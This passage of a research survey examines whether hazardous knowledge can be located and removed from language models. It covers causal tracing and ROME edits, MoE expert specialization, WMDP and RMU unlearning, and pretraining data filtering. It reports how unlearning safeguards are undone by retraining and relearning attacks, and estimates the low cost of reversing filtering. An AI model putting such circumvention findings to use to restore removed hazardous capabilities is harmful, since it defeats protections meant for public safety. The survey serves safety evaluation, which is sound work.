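In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in downtown" and "Seattle". To trace a fact, they ran the model three ways.

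1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model loses track of which building the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved vector back at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues as usual.

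They repeated the third run for each combination of token and layer. If restoring a vector made "Seattle" likely again, that vector carried information needed to predict it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar trace, in which the probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% without noise and 0.1% with it.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring the attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of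 the sentence.

Causal tracing is fairly coarse. To get a clear signal from the MLPs, researchers usually restore several neighboring layers at once, often five or ten. Ten MLPs in GPT-2 XL contain about 205 million weights, or 13% of the model. The method also tracks the model's activations, the temporary vectors it computes for one sentence, so it shows where a fact passes through the model but doesn't identify the weights that produced it.

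### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

Meng and colleagues next tested whether they could edit a fact by changing weights in one of these MLPs. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters only the second of the MLP's two matrices, which compresses the expanded vector back to the model's width. They treated this matrix as a lookup table. The expanded vector at the end of "Space Needle" is the key, and the matrix's output is the value, which carries what the model recalls about the building.

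To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a new matrix:

W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W, W′ | The matrix before and after the edit |
| k | The key for "Space Needle", averaged over short random texts that end with the name |
| v | The new value, which an optimizer adjusts until the model answers "Paris" |
| C | A summary of the keys that this layer receives on ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia |
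| u | The correction to the old value, scaled so that the edit comes out exactly |
| ᵀ | Turns a column of numbers into a row |

The old matrix returns Wk for the Space Needle, so the edit has to add v − Wk to make W′k equal v. For any other key j, the output changes by u × (kᵀC⁻¹j), which is small if j has little in common with k. Including C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

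A "rank-one" change is a single column multiplied by a single row. In GPT-2 XL, the column has 1,600 numbers and the row has 6,400, and their product slightly alters nearly all of the matrix's 10.24 million weights. So even a perfect edit doesn't isolate a few weights that a developer could leave out of a download to remove the fact.

The edits themselves, though, worked very well. Meng and colleagues compiled a set of false statements called CounterFact and inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model preferred the false answer to the true one in 100% of cases, after rounding, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On similar subjects that should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

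Some ROME edits break the model. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Earlier studies had found the same failure when the subject of the edited fact was a single token at the start of the prompt.

### Whether a trace shows where to edit

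Averaged over many facts, ROME edits worked best in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and tried a ROME edit at each one. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect.

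Tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6 of GPT-J, where researchers normally apply ROME, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages slightly understate the value of tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried five versions of the editing task with four editing methods. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and traces explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing also helped little in the version closest to what a developer would want before a release, which erased a fact by making the right answer less likely.

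Their explanation was that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This makes sense because each layer adds its output to a vector, and later layers read the running total. A trace measures what the original layers contributed to that total. An edit adds something new, which, if strong enough, can outweigh what the other layers add, whether they come before or after it. Changing the answer by editing layer 6 therefore shows that the answer can be controlled from that layer, but the original fact may have been stored in another layer, or in several.

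This matters more for deleting a fact than for editing it, because an edit can override the answer from one place, while deletion must remove every copy that could still produce it.

An example from Benz and colleagues suggests that edits override facts in this way. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa among its ten most likely tokens appears at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same layer as the old one. The edit seems to have bypassed the usual recall process, which is closer to suppressing the old fact than removing it.

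Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a stricter test of whether a successful edit shows where something is located in a model. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. They used an established method to select 16 heads that appeared to encode truthfulness. Optimized edits to those 16 worked about as well as training across all the heads, which would normally count as excellent evidence that truthfulness is located there. But optimized edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, and five of 24 randomly sampled single heads were as effective on their own. Although truthfulness is a general behavior and not a fact, the result makes it hard to treat any successful edit as proof of location.

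More recent work on tracing has had mixed results. Benz and colleagues found that the layer where tracing locates a fact could depend on the wording of the prompt. Tracing placed the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. For the Space Needle, the result shifted between layers 18 and 14. These few examples don't show how common the problem is.

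*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports evidence more favorable to tracing. It studies LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. Even the LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding, because it compares layers overall, while they compared individual facts. Tracing may identify the layers that generally matter for recall and still fail to locate a particular fact.

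### What happens when a layer is removed

Withholding removes weights, so experiments that disable part of a model are more directly relevant than editing experiments. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They disabled each layer by replacing its output with its output on unrelated prompts, and measured how much every other layer contributed to the original answer's score.

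When researchers disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. For example, when they disabled layer 18, layer 20 made up part of the loss. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that answer was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had contributed 10 points would lower the answer's score by only about 3.

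The model did this immediately, without further training. It had not been trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that the network learns to cope without them. A developer could therefore correctly identify a layer that supplies a fact, delete it, and still get the right answer from the model.

Later research offers other explanations for some of the model's apparent self-repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even when nothing has been disabled. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer's contribution is larger, so some of the apparent repair could be this reversal weakening when there is less to reverse. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also re-examines self-repair as partly a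 product of how researchers disable a component.

An ability can survive the loss of the part that seemed to produce it, and for a developer that matters more than why it survives. Real backups also seem to exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) identified components that had little effect in the intact model but became important after the researchers removed the primary ones. A search of the intact model would miss these backups, so the developer would have to search again after each deletion, and each round of deletion would risk harming something else.

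### Neurons that serve several features

Even with a complete list of the neurons involved in a fact, editing them may alter other knowledge that depends on them. A neuron here is one number in the MLP's expanded vector. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes neurons as commonly polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by assigning each one a direction nearly at right angles to the others.

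In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means they are identical. A large model can therefore fit far more than 4,096 features into that space with only slight interference. These features are "distributed" in van Gelder's stronger sense, because each direction usually spans many neurons and each neuron contributes to many features. Deleting one neuron weakens many features slightly and may not eliminate any of them.

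How much concepts share neurons depends on the architecture. Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts in 12 models by training simple classifiers to detect each concept from one or a few neurons. One neuron was often almost enough in MoE models, but often not in dense models, which use the whole MLP for every token. Concepts were easier to detect this way in OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion parameters per token, than in the dense OLMo-7B. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to have neurons more specific to single concepts.

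This is encouraging for efforts to separate knowledge in current models, since many of the largest are MoE models. But the concepts were things like parts of speech, LaTeX and programming code, which are much easier to tell apart than harmless and hazardous virology. A neuron that reliably indicates one concept may also have other functions that the classifier wasn't designed to detect.

### Whether experts specialize without being told to

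If an MoE model stored its knowledge of biology in a few experts, a developer could delete those experts almost as easily as an image decoder. Some evidence suggests that experts do specialize by subject. *MoE Lens* (2026) identified experts that specialized in particular domains across three kinds of data, and found that a single expert was often enough to approximate the model's next-token prediction. *SEUF* (2024) found that unlearning worked better when it targeted the expert the router most associated with a topic than when it targeted a random expert.

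Other studies suggest that experts specialize quite differently. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to label hundreds of experts by the text on which each had the most influence. Most handled narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than a broad subject like biology.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the most active experts are used for almost every subject. They grouped the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, into nine domains, one of which combined biology and medicine and included virology. In three MoE models, a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer received up to 70.5% of the routing weight, whatever the domain. Disabling the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the examples they highlight, mostly because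 the model more often gave no answer. They did not systematically compare this with disabling other experts, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the committee. Still, a developer who deleted the experts most active on biology could easily delete committee members, as Jin and colleagues also warned.

The router is a linear function of a token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts, which explains part of this pattern. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, showed that this produces differences between large collections of text, such as mathematics and general web pages, but that the pattern is much harder to interpret for individual questions. When they ran different models' solutions to the same mathematics problem through an MoE model, the solutions shared only about 60% of their most-used experts.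 This was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model was reading them, and different experts only once it began to answer.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile much of this by examining individual neurons within experts. In six MoE models, they scored every neuron by how much it contributed on text about medicine, mathematics, code and other domains, and kept the top 6.25% for each. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons. Samples from different domains shared 15–24%, still well above the 6.25% expected by chance. So neurons specialize considerably by subject, but they are inside experts that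 are also used for other subjects.

Deleting whole experts would therefore be a blunt way to remove a subject, and deleting individual neurons could be more precise. But only 28–40% of the neurons in a typical top set appeared in no other set, or about 2% of all the neurons in the experts. These figures somewhat understate specialization by subject, because some of the sets Zhou and colleagues compared covered the same subject in a different format. However, their medical category was very broad, and finding neurons that respond more to medicine than to code falls far short of showing that some neurons hold dangerous biology and play no part in ordinary medicine.

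All these models developed their own arrangement of which parts handle which subjects, without researchers specifying it. Researchers can instead assign a subject to a chosen location during training, which avoids having to search for it later but has to start before the model is finished.

### From one fact to a capability

The Space Needle's location in Seattle is a very small piece of knowledge, but Meng and colleagues note that one edit does not fully cover even that, because "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. They did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models.

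Competence in biology or computer security is a capability in Barez and colleagues' sense, so no single fact accounts for much of it. It also requires choosing among facts, combining them, planning and noticing mistakes. In a harmless equivalent, such as working out why a website is slow, a model uses facts about databases and networks, but it also has to form explanations and test them, as it would when diagnosing a faulty car. It may get around the loss of one fact about databases by inferring the answer from others or trying another approach, but losing the ability to test explanations makes it worse at nearly everything.

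Wang, Xu and colleagues found a hint that some MoE models keep specialist facts and reasoning partly separate. Question words and common grammatical words repeatedly activated members of the standing committee, while chemical symbols and biomedical terms were spread over many other experts. This was a small qualitative case study, but if the pattern is general, a developer might be able to remove specialist facts with limited damage to reasoning. The model would keep most of the reasoning that a hazardous capability needs and lack only the facts. The protection this gives depends on whether those facts are bottlenecks, as Thinking Machines proposes for some of biology, or whether the model could rederive them.

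A whole subject could also be easier to locate than any single fact in it. The trace for the Eiffel Tower moved by up to eight layers when the wording changed, but the neurons for medicine stayed fairly stable from one sample of text to another, probably because averaging over many documents reduces the effect of any one sentence's wording. The failure to find a reliable location for one fact is therefore good evidence against deleting facts one by one, but much weaker evidence that a subject can't be separated from the rest of the model. Testing that requires removing a whole subject and measuring what else the model loses.

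## Unlearning hazardous knowledge in finished models: the WMDP experiments

In unlearning experiments, researchers try to remove a whole subject, such as hazardous biology, from a finished model and measure what else the model loses. Since 2024, much of this work has used the same test, WMDP, and the same comparison method, RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses both.

### What WMDP asks

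*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 computer security and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

A public test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. The WMDP questions therefore cover knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step, a neighboring topic or a single component. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers also helped check the test for compliance with US export controls.

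The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Scores on the public questions therefore seem to be a fairly good measure of more dangerous knowledge.

WMDP scores are much weaker evidence of the ability to cause harm. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. A would-be attacker also needs materials and equipment. The multiple-choice format causes problems too. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that one way of unlearning stopped their model from producing an answer but not from recognizing it in a list. They also suspected that some computer-security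 questions are easy to guess, partly because the right answer is often the longest.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the test together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It uses two collections of text. The hazardous collection contains the biology papers behind the WMDP questions and passages from GitHub about attacking computers. The ordinary collection comes from Wikipedia. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

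L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary tokens

Here h(t) is the vector that the model computes for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the same vector in an unchanged copy of the model. The direction u is random and fixed during training, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the vectors for all hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, while the second keeps the vectors for ordinary text close to their original values.

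The later layers then receive a large vector with little information about the question, and the model gives a wrong or garbled answer. An earlier version of the method pushed the vectors in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that a random direction worked just as well, because the effect came from making the vectors larger.

RMU changes weights in only three layers. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32, the other 29 keep whatever they contributed to answering hazardous questions.

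The table gives the original scores in percent, before and after RMU. MMLU is the broad exam used to check general knowledge, and its virology and computer-security sections cover introductory material.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
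| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The overall MMLU score fell by two points at most, but MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose nearly all of its introductory virology knowledge with little effect on the average. College biology scores fell much less than virology scores, by five points at most.

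The loss of virology suggests that hazardous and harmless knowledge share weights, but the choice of ordinary text also contributed to the loss. The text came from general Wikipedia articles, which did not specify which biology to preserve. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because training on such similar text brought back some of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. This result is hard to explain if the two kinds of knowledge are separate.

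Li and colleagues also tested whether RMU had only hidden the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal vectors, and the classifiers did barely better than guessing. This shows that the vectors no longer contain the information, but the weights still could. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the hazardous computer-security text, its score recovered. They designed RMU for closed models, whose providers can unlearn just before offering the model to users, and acknowledged that it "does not mitigate risks from open-source models".

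### Separating hidden facts from newly taught ones

If a model's score recovers after training on hazardous text, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the new training may have taught it again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this problem for fine-tuning tests in general. In TOFU, a popular test about invented authors, training a model only on the facts it should keep may teach it some of the facts it should forget.

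*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) solved this by using facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining facts give no clue to the others, so if the model gets those right, the information must have survived unlearning.

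They applied this test to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using three unlearning methods: RMU, one that raises the model's error on the chosen facts, and one that trains it on wrong answers. The facts came from twentieth-century history, MMLU and the 785 WMDP questions left after the researchers removed overlapping ones. The main results cover unlearning that reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

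Their measure, the recovery rate, divides the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training run, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 75%, an unlearned model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 33%. With the same original score, a recovery rate of 88% means that about four fifths of the knowledge above guessing came back.

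Knowledge does not always come back in this test. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy was close to the 31% that a model reached after the same retraining without ever having learned the birth years. The test can therefore detect real removal. The result also suggests that experiments on facts added by fine-tuning overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training.

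In another check, they taught the model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then had it unlearn them by changing only the second half, to make sure that the information was still present. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%.

An unlearning method could still pass the test without removing the facts if it hid each one in a different place, so that retraining on some would not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, and Deeb and Roger see no easy way to divide a capability such as programming into independent parts.

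### Knowledge that returns after unrelated training

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that the new training does not have to concern the unlearned subject. They used general web text, which should teach a model very little about the topics in WMDP. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in their RMU experiments.

| Model and subject | Original | After RMU | After training on web text |
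|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, computer security | 42.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, computer security | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 |

The scores after RMU are below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often failed to answer. When Zephyr did answer a biology question, it was right 39% of the time, so it still showed some knowledge even before the new training. A second method, LLMU, failed in the same way. Doshi and Stickland concluded that unlearning had taught the models to filter hazardous questions but had left the information intact.

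They also found that rewording the questions could increase accuracy more than tenfold, but the largest increase was from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. The recovery after training on web text is much stronger evidence.

Later studies found the same weakness in other methods. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five methods on a different set of facts, and the facts returned in most of the unlearned models even after harmless retraining. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that training on text close to the unlearned subject generally undoes more of the unlearning than training on unrelated text. According to the same paper, multiple-choice scores alone can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

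### Newer methods designed to last

Several research groups have since reported unlearning that survives retraining. Sondej and Yang's result is perhaps the most interesting, because they also explain why earlier methods failed. In a small Llama model, they calculated that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Most of the change affected what the two facts share, such as the idea of a capital city. Almost any later training on ordinary text can repair these shared parts, which brings back the unlearned fact.

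Their method, CIR, finds directions in the model's vectors and training signals that are common to many texts. It removes these directions before calculating each change to the weights, so the change mostly affects what is specific to one fact. They stopped training once the model's error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Across 50 runs, unlearning achieved before the error had risen that much survived retraining, but most later unlearning did not.

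Sondej and Yang used Deeb and Roger's design to test CIR on Llama 3.1 8B. For biology, the drop in accuracy measured after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best earlier method they compared. For computer security, it was 30 times as large. These multiples are so large partly because the older methods barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the best older method can't have lowered the biology score by much more than one point.

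Other results are promising but narrower. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a Zephyr model unlearned with NPO, a standard method. Retraining raised the model's biology score from 26% to as much as 63%, about what Li and colleagues measured before any unlearning. With the paper's added protection, the score after the same retraining was 36%. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), Singh, Müller and colleagues trained models to answer "No idea", and little of the unlearned knowledge returned after several kinds of retraining, but they used ordinary facts rather than WMDP.

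Independent tests have been less favorable to such claims. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested nine earlier unlearning and tamper-resistance methods, not including CIR, and found that models treated with each one regained their WMDP biology scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes its own durable method, warns developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee.

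*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model has no obvious way to learn knowledge that the old one no longer shows. But it needs as many training steps as the original did, and a developer willing to do that much training could also consider leaving the hazardous documents out of the training data.

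### Shared weights or weak methods

RMU and similar methods clearly left hazardous knowledge in the weights, so publishing a model treated with them would also publish the knowledge. This supports the premise that such knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model. It is weaker evidence for the usual explanation, that the knowledge shares weights with harmless abilities.

Deeb and Roger's results suggest that RMU has a more basic problem than the trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping harmless knowledge. If that trade-off were the only obstacle, a developer could delete the hazardous knowledge by accepting enough damage to the rest of the model. But when Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to push accuracy on other material down to 25%, the model still recovered most of the historical dates after retraining. Dropping all protection for other abilities often made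 no difference either. RMU mostly disrupts the signals passing through three layers, so it may not have reached the places where the dates were stored.

Sondej and Yang's results support both explanations. In their account, shared representations caused the earlier failures, but a more selective method could largely avoid them. If independent tests confirm this, the second premise is too strong for individual facts that a developer can list in advance.

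CIR trained on sentences that restated the facts tested by 144 biology and 203 computer-security questions, whereas RMU used general collections of papers and code. Sondej and Yang expect that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Biology and security experts would have to list those facts, and the list would be too dangerous to publish.

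## Leaving hazardous data out of training: Deep Ignorance and its successors

Data filtering removes chosen documents before the model learns from them. The developer searches text, which people and programs can read, and doesn't have to list individual facts or find them among billions of unlabeled weights. The main public test is Deep Ignorance, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some with documents on hazardous biology and some without.

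### A keyword list and a classifier

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was first trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, about 410 million documents. A second phase added 50 billion tokens with a much higher share of scientific papers and question-answer pairs. The filter had two stages.

1. A language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of the biology papers behind WMDP, which left a list of 6,178 terms after checking. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them.
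2. A classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labeled documents, read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each one was to be hazardous.

The first stage is a simple word search that takes little computation, and it cleared more than 91% of the web documents for training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The strong filter used only the keyword list and discarded every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless, and discarded 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

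### What the filtered models knew

Many WMDP biology questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also reported scores on the remaining 868. In a third version of the test, the model never saw the four options together, and the software measured the probability the model assigned to each one separately. The table gives the results in percent. Random guessing scores 25% on all three versions.

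| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Without the easily guessed questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When the models could not compare the options, the filtered ones scored about as well as guessing. But on the 868 multiple-choice questions, their margin above guessing was about half the unfiltered model's. Some of that margin could come from real knowledge and some from clues that remain in the options. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

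These models had fairly little knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 72.4% on the full set of questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same filter would work on a more capable model.

Some commercial developers had already reported filtering their training data, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that none had published its method, the amount removed or the measured effect. That month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair was trained on all the data, and the other without documents that a classifier had scored as harmful. The filtering targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

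Filtering lowered the WMDP score of Anthropic's model from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its margin above guessing. The model showed no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. The strong filter in Deep Ignorance removed 46% of the margin above guessing on the full set of biology questions. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions and models, but much of the measured knowledge remained in both cases. Anthropic did not test how further training affected its filtered model.

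### Never learning and forgetting

O'Brien and colleagues ran that test by training their models further on the hazardous-biology papers behind WMDP. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

In a second test, the further training used only Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while scores quickly recovered in models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for hazardous text. Doshi and Stickland had seen the same recovery after RMU, which left the knowledge in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that filtering lasts because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never acquired.

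Someone can still teach a filtered model the missing knowledge. The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning amount to about 0.06% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues also consider computing a minor barrier and expect data to be the bottleneck. They think assembling good training text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that text on truly dangerous subjects may be even harder to obtain. The most important cost of restoring the knowledge is still a guess because, they say, nobody understands well how the effort put into collecting such text relates to its effect.

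Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies widely between experiments. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. It took 85 to 92 million tokens of biology for these models to match an unfiltered one, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which removed medical knowledge from a 1.8-billion-parameter model, filtering out whole documents gave only 1.5 times as much resistance as RMU. The experiments used different subjects, models and measures, so the "more than ten times" in Deep Ignorance shouldn't be read as a general rule.

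Filtering differs from withholding because the developer of a filtered model publishes every weight that training produced. Meta, by contrast, had a complete Chameleon model and disabled part of it before release. The unfiltered model in Deep Ignorance came from a separate training run, so the filtered models are not cut-down copies of it.

If a vaccine laboratory has a good reason to want the knowledge that was filtered out, the developer has no component to send it and would have to train a second model or supply the information in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues note that methods which collect the knowledge in removable parameters can produce a model with it and one without it. A developer who discovers after training that the filter missed something important also has to train again or fall back on unlearning. But a developer who trains only the filtered model has no fuller version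 that someone could steal.

### How many harmless documents the filter removes

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. On the test documents O'Brien and colleagues used, the keyword list had 98% recall and 44% precision. These figures are for the keyword list alone, though Shilov and colleagues attribute them to the classifier.

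Suppose a collection contains 1,000 hazardous documents. With 98.2% recall, the list flags 982 of them and misses 18. If those 982 are 44% of everything flagged, the list flags about 2,232 documents in total (982 / 0.44). The other 1,250 are harmless, so the developer loses about five harmless documents for every four hazardous ones it removes.

The loss of harmless documents is probably much greater on real web text. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, but such documents are far rarer on the web, so false alarms make up more of what the filter removes. The keyword list flagged 842 of every 10,000 web documents, and in the mildest version of the filter, the classifier confirmed only 94 of these as hazardous. If the classifier was right, the strong filter, which removed all 842, discarded 748 harmless documents, or about eight for each hazardous one. Over the whole web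 collection, that would be roughly 31 million harmless documents.

General test scores hardly changed, probably because the web has plenty of other text to learn from. But the harmless documents that a biology filter removes tend to contain words from virology and medicine, and general tests measure little of what a model loses in those fields. Chen and colleagues found that an aggressive filter mainly reduced their model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology.

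*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured a similar loss with a medical filter. In a random sample of documents, the filter caught 99% of the medical ones, but only 45% of the documents it flagged were medical. It removed a fifth of the training text. In the largest model, filtering raised the error on harmless biology questions about a third as much as on medical questions. A more balanced setting would have let 15% of the medical documents through.

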